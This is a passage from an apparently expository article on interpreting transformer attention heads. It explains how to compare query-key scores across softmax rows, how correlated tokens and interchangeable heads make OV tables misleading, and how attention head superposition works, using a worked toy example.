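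The divisor $\sigma_j$ also affects attention to the first token. The position vector for the first place in a text has an unusually large variance, so dividing by $\sigma_j$ shrinks the first token's scores towards zero. In the position-to-position term those scores are negative, so the first token ends up scoring higher than other distant tokens. Kamoda and colleagues suggest that this is one way GPT-2 makes the first token a default target when a head has nothing else to attend to. In longer texts, the preference for recent tokens can outweigh this effect.

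The weights do not show how the model turns this behaviour off for words that are already single tokens. These words need no reassembly, but the preference for close, likely predecessors applies to them too. Kamoda and colleagues leave this question to later work. Their method also relies on features that newer models lack. Llama 3 and Gemma 2 have no bias terms in their linear layers, so the terms that depend only on the source disappear, and models with rotary encoding have no position vectors to separate from the tokens.

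## Putting query-key scores on a comparable scale

A skip-trigram listing that fixes a source token and ranks its destinations compares scores from different rows of the expanded QK matrix. Softmax converts each destination's row of scores into attention weights separately, so adding the same constant to every score in a row doesn't change the weights.

### Why a constant added to a row changes nothing

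Suppose we add the same number $c$ to every score $s_{ij}$ in the row of destination $i$. The attention weight on source $j$ becomes

$$\frac{e^{s_{ij}+c}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}+c}} = \frac{e^c\, e^{s_{ij}}}{e^c \sum_k e^{s_{ik}}} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}} = A_{ij}$$

The factor $e^c$ cancels, so the weights stay the same. This holds for any $c$, and each destination can have a different one. *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* (2024) includes this result as a theorem and concludes that differences between scores fully determine attention. Dividing one weight by another shows what such a difference means:

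$$s_{ij} - s_{ik} = \log \frac{A_{ij}}{A_{ik}}$$

If one source scores 1 higher than another in the same row, it gets about 2.7 times as much attention in every text that contains both. A single score doesn't determine how much attention a source gets, so a raw score of 4 in one row may mean less attention than a 3 in another.

In the toy head, "in" gives the start token, "the" and "keep" scores of 0, 1 and 3. Adding 10 to each score raises the exponentials from 1, 2.72 and 20.09 to about 22,026, 59,874 and 442,413, but "keep" still has 0.844 of the total. The score for "keep" from "in" rises from 3 to 13, which moves it above the unchanged score of 4 from "at", although the head behaves exactly as before.

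A real head can produce such a shift through its key vectors. Suppose the toy head has two dimensions, with query vectors $(1, 0)$ for "in" and $(0, 1)$ for "at", and key vectors $(0, 2)$ for the start token, $(1, -5)$ for "the" and $(3, 4)$ for "keep". Their dot products are the scores in the toy table. Adding $(10, 0)$ to all three keys raises every score in the "in" row by 10 and leaves the "at" row unchanged. More generally, adding a vector $r$ to every key, as GPT-2 does with its key bias, shifts row $i$ by $q_i \cdot r$, where $q_i$ is the destination's query vector. This shift usually differs between destinations, so it can change their ranking without changing the model's behavior.

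Training doesn't fix the constants either. For small changes $\delta s$ in the scores, a formula in *Nonequilibrium Phases of Repulsive Self-Attention* (2026), a study of attention as a physical system, gives the change in an attention weight as

$$\delta A_{ij} = A_{ij}\Big(\delta s_{ij} - \sum_k A_{ik}\,\delta s_{ik}\Big)$$

If all the changes in a row are equal, the sum equals $\delta s_{ij}$ because the weights add to one, so the bracket is zero. The model's loss therefore has no slope in this direction. Any constant in a trained row comes from the starting weights, any penalty on large weights, and changes that training made for other reasons.

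### What this means for the 2021 listings

Elhage and colleagues warned about this problem but described no correction. They coloured the destinations in their examples by the size of the QK entry. Schoeninger reports the same warning from the full listings. The selection rule he records uses the maximum QK score without adjusting for the destination, so the listings most likely rank raw scores.

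In the toy head, the harmless shift of 10 makes "in" the top destination for all three sources, including the start token, where it used to rank below "at". The product of maxima in the selection rule rises from $4 \times 2 = 8$ to $13 \times 2 = 26$ for "keep", though the head gives "keep" no more attention than before. In a real listing, one warning sign would be that the same few destinations rank at the top for many unrelated sources.

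Many of the published patterns make sense as pieces of English, Python or LaTeX, which would be unlikely if row constants had dominated the scores in those heads. The patterns could still be listed in the wrong order, though. This problem doesn't affect the finding that 10 of 12 heads copy, because the eigenvalue test behind it uses only the OV matrix.

Later work has ranked raw dot products too. *attention feature tables in gemma 2 residual streams*, a blog post, lists the highest query-key products between features in one layer of Google's Gemma 2 2B language model, without running the model. Its author found the OV side generally easier to interpret than the QK side. One possible reason is that scores in different rows aren't comparable, though the QK side would be harder to read anyway because it involves pairs of features and a softmax.

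Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* when tracing why a head attends to a particular token. Their earlier method estimated how much each upstream part of the model contributed to the raw score for that token. But a part that raises every score in the row equally has no effect on attention, however much it adds to that one score. The newer version removes a contribution, recomputes the whole row and checks how the attention weight changes. On a task where GPT-2 small must work out which of two people receives something, the average trace shrank from 639 connections to 154. They also changed how they defined the contributions, so only part of this reduction may come from using the full row.

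### The exact correction depends on the text

Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula shows what a correct adjustment would be:

$$\log A_{ij} = s_{ij} - L_i, \qquad L_i = \log \sum_k e^{s_{ik}}$$

The sum runs over the sources in the text. Subtracting $L_i$ from a score gives the logarithm of the attention weight, which we can compare between destinations. However, $L_i$ changes with the text. The table below gives the toy head's attention to "keep" in three texts.

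| Other sources in the text | "in" → "keep" | "at" → "keep" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start token | 0.953 | 0.881 |
| Start token and one "the" | 0.844 | 0.881 |
| Start token and eight "the" | 0.469 | 0.880 |

"At" gives "the" a score of −5, so additional copies of "the" barely reduce its attention to "keep". "In" gives "the" a score of 1, and eight copies together get slightly more attention than "keep". So "in" attends to "keep" more than "at" does in the shortest text and less in the other two. No fixed pair of row constants can order the two destinations correctly in all three texts. So any normalisation that uses only the weights replaces $L_i$ with a quantity that is right for some texts and wrong for others.

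### Subtracting the start token's score

One option is to subtract the score for the start token. The result, $s_{ij} - s_{i,\text{start}}$, is the logarithm of the ratio between the source's attention and the start token's. For "keep" it is $3 - 0 = 3$ from "in" and $4 - 2 = 2$ from "at", so "keep" gets about 20 times the start token's attention from "in" and 7.4 times from "at", whatever else the text contains. This ranks "in" above "at", as in the text without "the".

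The start token is a natural reference because every token in a text can attend to it. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) points out that this is true only of the first token, since models of this kind block attention to later positions. To check that this blocking makes the first token special, the researchers trained a GPT-2 model without it for the first ten tokens, and a different token came to dominate attention. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2025) report that language models give the first token a lot of attention even when its meaning is irrelevant, a pattern known as an attention sink. If a head attends to the first token by default, a source token's score relative to the first token's measures how strongly the source draws attention away from it.

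The reference score has to be the one the model actually uses at the first position. Kamoda and colleagues found that in GPT-2, the position vector for the first position helps make it a default target for attention. A token-to-token table leaves out this contribution, so its column for the start token could be a poor baseline. Even with the correct baseline, the difference in scores determines only the ratio of two attention weights and does not account for the share that goes to other tokens.

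Some models have a fixed baseline built in. *From Attention to Activation* also tested softmax-1, a modified softmax that adds 1 to the denominator. This is equivalent to adding an extra source that always scores 0 and contributes nothing to the output. In such a model, the row constant does affect attention. In the toy head, adding 10 to the "in" row would raise the attention on "keep" from 0.810 to 0.844. The paper found no difference in stability, convergence or performance between GPT-2 models trained with softmax-1 and those trained with standard softmax.

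### Subtracting the row mean

Another option is to subtract the average score in the row. For the three toy sources, the average is 1.33 for "in" and 0.33 for "at". "Keep" then scores 1.67 from "in" and 3.67 from "at", so "at" comes first, the opposite of the result with the start token.

This correction takes little compute, even for a full vocabulary. The row mean is the dot product of the query with the average key vector, so we can subtract that average from every key before searching for large entries. Subtracting the start token's score works the same way, with the start token's key vector in place of the average. Neither correction requires computing the full table of 2.5 billion entries.

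An unweighted mean gives a rare misspelling as much weight as a common word such as "the". Weighting each source token by its frequency makes the mean more representative of ordinary text. If 10% of tokens are the start token, 80% are "the" and 10% are "keep", the weighted means are 1.1 for "in" and −3.4 for "at". Relative to these means, "keep" scores 1.9 from "in" and 7.4 from "at".

In both versions, very low scores pull the mean down although they barely affect attention, and weighting doesn't fix this. If "at" scored "the" at −50 instead of −5, its attention on "keep" would remain 0.881, but its score for "keep" relative to the unweighted mean would rise from 3.67 to 18.67.

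We can work out when the mean is a reasonable substitute for $L_i$. With $n$ sources whose scores have mean $\mu_i$ and variance $\sigma_i^2$,

$$L_i \approx \log n + \mu_i + \frac{\sigma_i^2}{2}$$

The approximation holds when the scores differ little, or when there are very many of them and they are normally distributed. Because $\log n$ is the same for all destinations in a given text, subtracting the mean puts rows on a common scale if their variances are similar. The further correction is 0.5 for a row with a standard deviation of 1 and 4.5 for a row with a standard deviation of 3. The toy rows have variances of about 1.6 and 14.9, so subtracting the mean works poorly for them.

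### Softmax over the whole vocabulary

Applying softmax to an entire row of the table exponentiates the scores, so very low ones no longer distort the result. In the toy head, whose only sources are the start token, "the" and "keep", this gives 0.844 for "in" and 0.881 for "at". These are also the attention weights in a text that contains each source once.

A text that contained each of 50,000 tokens once would be very unusual. If "keep" scored 3 and all other sources scored 0, "keep" would get a share of only 0.0004, even though it would get most of the attention in a short text. A single token with a score of 12 would take about three quarters of the row's total, because $e^{12}$ is about 163,000 and the other 50,000 tokens contribute about 1 each. If that token never appears in real texts, the other values in the row are misleadingly low.

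Multiplying each exponential by the token's frequency solves most of this. With the earlier frequencies of 10%, 80% and 10%, "keep" gets 0.469 from "in" and 0.880 from "at", as in the text with eight copies of "the". These frequencies describe a typical text, but a page of Python has different frequencies from a novel, and even within a novel the words before "in" differ from those before "at". This correction also takes more computation than subtracting a key vector, because it needs an extra pass through the table to total each row.

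### Ranks and cosine similarity

Ranks avoid the question of scale. "Keep" is the top source for both "in" and "at", so the two destinations tie. Adding a constant to a row or multiplying it by a positive number leaves its ranks unchanged, but the multiplication does change attention. If we double the toy head's scores, the attention from "in" to "keep" rises from 0.844 to 0.980. *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* describes the limiting case, in which the scores grow until attention concentrates on the highest one and only their order matters. Ranks suit heads close to that limit.

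They also depend on which other tokens appear in the text. Suppose tokens that make up 1% of running text score higher than "keep" for some destination. If we treat the sources as independent draws, a text with 100 other sources contains none of these tokens with probability $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. With 2,000 other sources, the probability is practically zero. So even if a source ranks near the top of a vocabulary of 50,000, a long text may almost always contain a token that scores higher.

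Cosine similarity divides the dot product of two vectors by the product of their lengths. With the two-dimensional vectors above, the key for "keep" has length 5 and both queries have length 1, so the similarities are 0.6 for "in" and 0.8 for "at". But row constants still affect cosine similarity. Adding $(10, 0)$ to all the keys changes no attention weight, yet the similarities become 0.96 for "in" and 0.29 for "at", which reverses their order.

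McCormick (2025) uses a different cosine measure in a walkthrough of BERT, an older Google language model. He multiplies a head's query and key matrices into one matrix, applies it to a word's embedding, and lists the vocabulary embeddings closest in direction to the result. For "couch", one head gives "couch" at 0.23, "sofa" at 0.20 and "lagoon" at 0.17. If all the vocabulary embeddings have the same length, as normalised embeddings nearly do, this amounts to dividing each row of scores by its own constant. The division doesn't change the ranking of sources for a given destination, so the method works well for finding what a word matches. Comparing scores across destination words is less informative, because the division removes any difference in how strongly those words match their top sources.

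### Which reference suits which question

The candidates give conflicting answers about the same two entries:

| Normalisation | "in"–"keep" | "at"–"keep" | Higher | Text for which it suits the comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3 | 4 | "at" | None in particular |
| Minus start score | 3 | 2 | "in" | The start token is the main competitor |
| Minus row mean | 1.67 | 3.67 | "at" | Many sources, and rows with similar variance |
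| Minus frequency-weighted mean | 1.9 | 7.4 | "at" | As above, with sources in typical proportions |
| Softmax over the vocabulary | 0.844 | 0.881 | "at" | Each source occurs once |
| Frequency-weighted softmax | 0.469 | 0.880 | "at" | Sources occur in typical proportions |
| Rank within the row | 1 | 1 | Tie | Nearly all attention goes to the top source |
| Cosine of query and key | 0.6 | 0.8 | "at" | None in particular |

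"At" comes first in more rows, but that doesn't settle the ranking, because several of the rows share the assumption that "the" competes with "keep". When "the" is absent, "in" attends more to "keep" than "at" does. The toy head suggests that no normalisation is right until we specify the competing sources.

To find out which sources a destination prefers, we can rank the raw scores in its row without normalising them. The start token is the right reference for testing whether a source can draw a head away from its default. The frequency-weighted softmax is the best of these choices for a general listing of which destinations attend to a source in ordinary text. It is still worth repeating that listing with the start token as reference, because a destination that ranks high on both lists is a safer finding than one whose rank changes a lot.

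For a particular text, we can compute the attention weights. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) does this in a tool for exploring the attention heads of large models. The tool sorts examples from real text by their weight after softmax. The pattern then depends on which texts the researcher has collected, whereas the tables cover every pair of tokens.

Another way to make the reference explicit is to compare the same sources under two queries. *Bits, Not Boxes* (2026) does this for models that process images and text. For each part of an image, the researchers measure how its share of a head's attention changes when a real question replaces a reference prompt. The score is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the two shares, so a score of 1 means that the share has doubled. The same image tokens compete for attention both times, so the comparison doesn't mix two different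 sets of tokens. The researchers also prove that any term added to a token's score under both prompts doesn't affect how the tokens rank.

For the toy head, the corresponding calculation is a difference of differences. "Keep" scores higher than the start token by 3 in the row for "in" and by 2 in the row for "at", so the gap is larger for "in" by 1, or about 1.4 bits. If we compare "keep" with "the" instead, the gaps are 2 and 9, so the gap is larger for "at" by 7. The row constants cancel in both cases, but the sign of the result still depends on which token we compare "keep" with.

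Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, choose the comparison according to the feature they want to isolate. They pair each query $q$ with a key $k^+$ that matches it on that feature and a key $k^-$ that doesn't, while keeping other properties the same, and compute

$$\mathbb{E}\big[q\,(k^+)^T\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[q\,(k^-)^T\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[q\,(k^+ - k^-)^T\big]$$

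where $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over many examples. Adding the same vector to all keys leaves $k^+ - k^-$ unchanged, so row constants cannot affect the result. They tested the method on small attention heads that had to find an item matching two hidden properties. Exchanging the parts of two keys that the method had linked to these properties moved all of the attention from the original item to the new one. Random parts of the same size moved much less. The researchers acknowledge that people decide what counts as a match, and that this may not correspond to the units the model uses.

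### Constants and scales elsewhere in the head

Adding a constant to a column of the QK matrix, unlike adding one to a row, changes attention because it raises a source's score for every destination. If we add 1 to all scores for "keep", its weight rises from 0.844 to 0.936 when the destination is "in" and from 0.881 to 0.953 when it is "at". For a small increase $\delta$, the weight rises by about $A_{ij}(1 - A_{ij})\,\delta$, which is largest when the source has half of the attention.

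GPT-2's key bias shifts rows and cancels, but its query bias shifts columns and must be kept. For the same reason, subtracting the mean key vector is harmless, but subtracting the mean query vector removes part of the head's behaviour. Some analyses of large models subtract both. The resulting scores may still be useful for finding which pairs match unusually well, but they no longer give the model's attention weights.

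In the OV matrix, each column has a free constant. Suppose we add $d$ to every entry in a source token's column. When the head gives this source an attention weight of $A_{ij}$, every output token's logit rises by $A_{ij}\,d$. The final softmax runs over the output tokens, so it cancels this shared increase, and the model's predictions don't change. An OV entry therefore has meaning only relative to the other entries in its column. For example, if the column for "keep" has 2 for "mind" and "bay" and 0 for everything else, changing the 2s to 7s and the 0s to 5s would give the same predictions.

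Subtracting the column mean fixes the constant, but an entry of +2 still doesn't determine how much more probable the output becomes, because that also depends on the other tokens' logits, just as an attention weight depends on the other keys' scores. In the example text, the head raises the logits of "mind" and "bay" by 1.69 after "in". If both words had a probability of 1% without the head, "mind" rises to about 5%. If "bay" instead had a probability of 50%, "mind" rises from 1% to only about 1.7%, because most of the added probability goes to "bay".

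Adding a constant to an OV row, which holds one output token's entries for all source tokens, changes the predictions. Because the attention weights sum to one, the head then adds that constant to the output token's logit in every text. The direct path or another head could supply or cancel the same amount equally well.

Finally, the individual query and key matrices have no fixed scale. Multiplying $W_Q$ by 10 and dividing $W_K$ by 10 makes the queries ten times longer and the keys ten times shorter, but leaves $W_{QK}$ and every score unchanged. We can also rescale a single dimension. In the two-dimensional toy head, doubling the second number in each query and halving it in each key changes no scores. But the key for "keep" becomes $(3, 2)$, and its cosine similarity rises from 0.6 to 0.83 with "in" and falls from 0.8 to 0.55 with "at". The lengths of query and key vectors and the angles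 between them therefore depend partly on an arbitrary split between the two matrices. The expanded QK matrix avoids this ambiguity because it contains only their product.

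## Allowing for correlated tokens and interchangeable heads

With its attention weights held fixed, a one-layer attention-only model is a generalised linear model, which passes a weighted sum of inputs through a fixed function. The fixed function here is softmax. To find the inputs, we take one head $h$ and one destination $i$, and add up the attention weights of all copies of a source token $w$ in the text:

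$$a^h_w = \sum_{j \text{ with token } w} A^h_{ij}$$

We can call $a^h_w$ the token's attention share. Let $D$ be the direct path's table $W_U W_E$ and $M^h$ the head's expanded OV matrix. If the destination token is $b$, the logit of output $k$ is

$$\ell_k = D_{k,b} + \sum_h \sum_w M^h_{k,w}\, a^h_w$$

A single attention layer is mostly a generalised linear model, in which the attention shares are the inputs and the OV entries are their coefficients. This is perhaps unsurprising since, as Elhage and colleagues remark, ordinary one-layer neural networks are generalised linear models too. With twelve heads and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 600,000 attention shares, nearly all of them zero in any one text.

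Coefficients are easy to misread when the inputs are correlated. Attention shares are correlated because some words tend to occur together and different heads can attend to the same token. Each head's shares also add to one, so a larger share for one token leaves less for the others.

### Tokens that occur together

Suppose that "Kuala" and "Lumpur" are single tokens, that they always occur together in the training text, and that a head always gives both the same attention, say 0.4 each. Their OV entries for the output "Malaysia" could be 2 and 0, 1 and 1, or 3 and −1. The head's contribution is the same in all three cases:

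| OV entries for "Kuala" and "Lumpur" | Both in the text | Only "Kuala", at 0.4 | Only "Lumpur", at 0.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 and 0 | +0.8 | +0.8 | 0 |
| 1 and 1 | +0.8 | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| 3 and −1 | +0.8 | +1.2 | −0.4 |

Each row of the tables would lead a reader to a different conclusion. The first would suggest that "Lumpur" has nothing to do with "Malaysia", and the last that it makes "Malaysia" less likely. But the three heads behave identically on all the text in the training data.

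If the two entries were free parameters, training would change both by the same amount at every step, because their inputs are always equal. Their sum would settle at 2, and their difference would stay at its random starting value. A penalty on squared weights would favour 1 and 1, whose squares add to 2, over the other pairs, whose squares add to 4 and 10. In a real head the entries also depend on weights that many tokens share, so neither argument is enough to predict what a given table will contain.

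Statisticians call this problem collinearity. When the correlation is imperfect, as it usually is, the data still determine the coefficients, but only loosely. In an ordinary regression with two inputs whose correlation is $r$, the variance of each estimated coefficient grows by a factor of $1/(1-r^2)$, which is about 2 for a correlation of 0.7 and about 50 for 0.99. In *Collinearity* (2013), a review for ecologists, Dormann, Elith and colleagues compared methods for handling the problem. They found that the traditional warning threshold, a correlation above 0.7 or below −0.7, was a good indicator of when the distortion becomes severe. Every method they tested predicted less accurately once the correlations between the inputs changed, and they concluded that careful choices reduce the problem but cannot solve it.

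For a language model, such a change happens when tokens that usually occur together appear apart. A page about Kuala Kangsar, another Malaysian town, contains "Kuala" without "Lumpur". The three heads in the table would then raise "Malaysia" by 0.8, 0.4 and 1.2. A language model is trained on far more data than an ecologist has. The extra data makes loosely determined coefficients more precise, but it doesn't help with tokens that never occur apart.

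### Large weights on uninformative inputs

Correlation can also give a large weight to an input that carries no information about the target. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, warn brain researchers about this. Their simplest example has two measurement channels. Channel 1 records a signal of interest plus a disturbance, such as the heartbeat, and channel 2 records only the disturbance:

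$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d$$

The best way to recover the signal is to subtract the second channel from the first, $s = x_1 - x_2$, so the weights are 1 and −1. Someone who used the size of the weights to locate the signal would conclude that it is equally present in both channels.

The misleading weight can be positive and larger than the informative one. In a second example, Haufe and colleagues simulate two experimental conditions that differ in channel 1 but not in channel 2. Channel 1 alone has a correlation of 0.83 with the condition, and channel 2 has 0.04. The optimal linear classifier reaches a correlation of 0.92 by giving channel 2 twice the weight of channel 1. This works because the noise in the two channels is negatively correlated, so adding channel 2 cancels much of the noise in channel 1.

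Inputs like channel 2 are known as suppressor variables. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example. A disease may depend on blood pressure and not on age, but normal blood pressure rises with age, so a good model has to correct for age by giving it a weight. The paper also points out that if the inputs were independent, the same weights would mean that each input contributed its own evidence about the target, so we can't tell from the weights alone which case applies.

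A token can be a suppressor too. Dollar signs appear in LaTeX formulas and in prices. Suppose a head's attention share for "$" is $s + d$, where $s$ comes from mathematics and $d$ from prices, and its share for "USD" is $d$. If prices are equally common in texts with and without mathematics, "USD" is no evidence for or against the output "lambda". The head still does best by raising "lambda" for "$" and lowering it by the same amount for "USD", because this cancels $d$ and leaves $s$. This ignores the requirement that the shares add to one. The OV table would then contain a strong negative entry from "USD" to "lambda", and a reader could wrongly conclude that texts about American money seldom mention lambda.

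*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) cites examples of this kind as refuting the common belief that linear models are easy to interpret. This matters for Elhage and colleagues' comparison of their model to a very large linear regression. The comparison describes the computation accurately. If we raise the attention share of "USD" by 0.1 and hold the others fixed, the logit of "lambda" changes by exactly a tenth of the OV entry. An OV entry therefore correctly describes what the head does with a token, but it doesn't reliably show which tokens predict which outputs in real text, or why training produced the entry.

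Haufe and colleagues also show how to get from weights to a description of the data. They call the weight vector a filter, because it extracts the signal, and they call the vector that shows where the signal appears a pattern. For a single output, the pattern is proportional to the covariance between each input and the model's output. In the example with weights 1 and 2, the noise has variances of 1.02 and 0.15 and a covariance of −0.30. Multiplying this covariance matrix by the weights gives

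$$\begin{pmatrix} 1.02 & -0.30 \\ -0.30 & 0.15 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.42 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

so the pattern correctly gives channel 2 a zero. (The difference between the conditions adds only to the first entry.) With one output, filter and pattern agree when the inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable. Haufe and colleagues say that brain recordings hardly ever have uncorrelated channels, and running text doesn't have uncorrelated tokens either.

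### An exact trade with the direct path

Even if words occurred independently of one another, the OV table would not be unique, because the direct path can cancel any constant that we add to a row of the table. To shift all the rows at once, take a vector $v$ with one entry per output token, add it to every column of the head's OV table, and subtract it from every column of the direct path's table. The logits become

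$$\sum_j A_{ij}\,(M t_j + v) + (D t_i - v) = \sum_j A_{ij} M t_j + D t_i + v\,\Big(\sum_j A_{ij} - 1\Big)$$

The last bracket is zero because the attention weights add to one, so the logits are unchanged in every text. This works for any $v$, and we can subtract $v$ from another head's OV table instead.

In the toy head, the OV entries for "mind" are 2 from "keep" and 0 from both "the" and the start token. Adding 5 to each gives 7, 5 and 5. When the destination is "in", the head now raises "mind" by $0.844 \times 7 + 0.114 \times 5 + 0.042 \times 5 \approx 6.69$. The direct path contributes 5 less, so the total is still 1.69. But "the" and the start token now seem to raise "mind" strongly. Under the selection rule that Schoeninger recorded, the product of maxima rises from 0 to 5 for "the" and from 0 to 10 for the start token, so both could enter the listing.

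This trade is easy in a real head if its value vectors include a bias, as GPT-2's do. Since the attention weights sum to one, the head writes the same constant vector, $W_O b_V$, into the residual stream at every position, and a bias on the logits could have the same effect. Without a value bias, the trade requires a direction in which all embeddings have the same component. The trade is not exact in a model with softmax-1, where the attention weights of the real sources sum to less than one.

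We can remove this ambiguity by subtracting each OV row's weighted mean from the row and adding it to the direct path. If "keep" gets 10% of the head's attention in typical text, the weighted mean of the "mind" row is 0.2 in the original table and 5.2 in the shifted one. After the subtraction, both tables have 1.8 for "keep" and −0.2 for the other two tokens. Each entry then measures a source's effect on an output relative to the head's average effect on that output. We still have to choose the weights, but here they only set the zero point and don't change the differences between sources.

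A head that attends only to the current token allows a much larger trade. Its term in the logits is $M t_i$, which has the same form as the direct path's $D t_i$. We can add any table to $M$ and subtract it from $D$ without changing the logits, so the logits determine only the sum $M + D$. If a head attends only partly to the current token, as the positional head from the original study does, we can make this trade only to that extent.

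### Heads that do each other's work

Two heads can trade in the same way whenever their attention to a source rises and falls together. Suppose head 1 always gives "keep" twice as much attention as head 2, for example 0.8 and 0.4. The following OV entries for "mind" then give identical predictions:

| Entry in head 1 | Entry in head 2 | Rise in "mind" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0 | $0.8 \times 2 = 1.6$ |
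| 0 | 4 | $0.4 \times 4 = 1.6$ |
| 1 | 2 | $0.8 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 2 = 1.6$ |

This is the fungibility that Elhage and colleagues warned about. Someone who reads only head 1 in the second row sees that it attends strongly to "keep" but has no effect on "mind". In regression terms, the two heads supply collinear inputs. This collinearity comes from the heads' QK matrices, which training adjusts at the same time as the OV tables, whereas the correlation between "Kuala" and "Lumpur" comes from the language.

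The same reasoning applies to the direct path when the overlap is only partial. Suppose "mind" and "touch" are equally likely after "keep … in", and both should have logits 5 above that of some reference word. If the direct path already puts "touch" 4.5 above that word after every "in" and "mind" only 3 above it, the head has to add 0.5 for "touch" and 2 for "mind". A list of the head's largest entries would include "mind" and might well omit "touch", although the text supports both equally. Elhage and colleagues say that the direct path represents a kind of residual. That description therefore applies to every table in the model, since each entry is what remains to be added after the other paths' contributions.

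### Entries that share the same weights

Trading the quantities discussed so far doesn't change the predictions. Low rank produces large entries for a different reason. An expanded matrix is the product of two thin factors, so at most one entry in about 390 can vary freely. Most of the numbers in those factors aren't specific to the head. Only the 98,304 weights in $W_V$ and $W_O$ are the head's own, and they determine its whole OV table.

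Changing one entry of the OV table also changes others, and we can estimate by how much. Each output token has a vector of 64 numbers (a row of $W_U W_O$), and an entry is the dot product of this vector with the source token's value vector. Suppose training raises the entry from "Back" to "forth" by 1 with the smallest possible change to the value vector of "Back". If all the output vectors have the same length, the entry for every other output changes by the cosine of the angle between its vector and that of "forth". For random directions in 64 dimensions, these cosines have a standard deviation of 0.125, and the largest among 50,000 outputs will be about 0.5. So an unrelated word would rise by about half as much as "forth" because its vector happens to point in a similar direction. The output vectors of a trained model are not random, and related words tend to have similar ones, so some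 of this spread is useful.

In practice, training changes weights that affect many sources as well as many outputs. In a note for Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023), Olah works out how connections interfere when a network squeezes them into too few dimensions. For an OV table, his formula implies that strengthening the connection from source $a$ to output $c$ also changes the one from $a'$ to $c'$, in proportion to

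$$(\text{similarity of } a \text{ and } a') \times (\text{similarity of } c \text{ and } c')$$

If two similarities are both 0.5, the by-product is a quarter the size of the intended effect. Olah notes that the interference can be constructive. For example, a head that learns to copy " Ralph" may partly learn to copy "Ralph" without the space.

Training removes by-products only where they raise the loss. The slope of the loss with respect to an output's logit is the probability that the model gives that output, minus one if the output is correct. If the direct path already gives a wrong word a probability of one in ten million, a head can raise its logit by 0.5 with almost no effect on the loss. The slope with respect to a QK entry can be zero, since a score affects the loss only if the source and destination occur in the same text, in the right order. Two tokens that each appear in one text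 out of 100,000 would appear together in one out of 10 billion if they were independent. The score between them is then almost entirely a by-product of what the head learned about other pairs, and training does not keep it small. The large entry from "IN" to "utions", described earlier, is a measured case of a by-product that training left in place.

### Toy models with more skip-trigrams than heads

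A single head can't produce both "keep … in → mind" and "keep … at → bay" without also producing "keep … in → bay" and "keep … at → mind". In the same notes from Anthropic, Jermyn, Olah and Henighan call such patterns OV-incoherent, meaning that several destinations attend to one source and the right output depends on the destination. To see what a model does when it has many of these patterns to learn and few heads, they trained small one-layer transformers with trivial embeddings on random sequences in which certain OV-incoherent skip-trigrams occurred more often than chance. When there were more incompatible skip-trigrams than heads, the trained model spread each one over at least two heads. They called this attention head superposition and advised caution about studying any head by itself.

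Two months later, Conerly, Jermyn and Olah corrected part of this account in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023). They had studied a simpler model with two heads and found that two are enough for a large number of OV-incoherent skip-trigrams with the same source, with no errors at all. Applied to the "keep" example, their algorithm is:

1. Head A always attends from the current token to itself. It raises "mind" after "in" and "bay" after "at", whether or not "keep" has occurred.
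2. Head B attends to "keep" if the text contains it, and adds nothing to the logits in that case. If "keep" is absent, head B attends to the current token and subtracts exactly what head A adds.

Head A's prediction stands if "keep" is present, and otherwise the two heads cancel. By the trade described earlier, the direct path could in principle take over head A's work, so a full model might need only one head for this. However, the algorithm requires a common source. If the model also had to learn "hold … in → contempt", head A would raise both "mind" and "contempt" after "in", and head B could only cancel both or neither.

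Head A's table contains "in → mind" and head B's contains the opposite, but "keep" has an empty OV column in both heads. The selection rule therefore gives "keep" a score of zero and omits it from the listing, even though the whole behaviour depends on it. The division between heads was less neat in trained models, where each head implemented a subset of the skip-trigrams. The researchers were no longer certain that "superposition" was the right word.

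The case for superposition is clearer in a later toy model by Jermyn, Olah and Conerly, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). They generated target outputs, with negative values set to zero, from five heads whose OV weights and attention patterns were random and mostly zeros. They then trained a model to reproduce these outputs with two heads. Each of the two was a weighted sum of the original five, with the same weights used for the attention patterns and the OV matrices.

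Let $m_f$ be the pair of mixing weights for original head $f$, $A^f$ its attention pattern and $W^f$ its OV matrix. Multiplying out the two mixed heads gives

$$\text{output} = \sum_{f} \sum_{g} (m_f \cdot m_g)\; \big[\text{move information with } A^f, \text{ transform it with } W^g\big]$$

The model needs only the terms with $f = g$. Every other term is an error that combines the attention pattern of one original head with the OV matrix of another. Avoiding all these errors would require the five vectors $m_f$ to be at right angles to one another, but only two can be in two dimensions. Five unit vectors spaced evenly around a circle have dot products of 0.31 for neighbours and −0.81 for the rest. The errors matter little when patterns and OV matrices are mostly zeros, because two of the original heads seldom act on the same numbers at once. The final step also removes many of the negative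 errors.

The trained model's mixing weights formed a regular geometric arrangement, like those Anthropic had found earlier in small networks that store more features than they have dimensions. A table for either of the two trained heads would blend five tables and match none of them. With dense OV matrices, the researchers mostly saw no superposition. One important difference from a language model is that the experiment mixes ready-made attention patterns and can give them negative weights, whereas a softmax produces only positive ones. Anthropic presents all of these notes as preliminary, like remarks at a lab meeting. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues later found evidence of attention superposition in an 18-layer language model (*Progress on Attention*).

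### Weighting entries by co-occurrence

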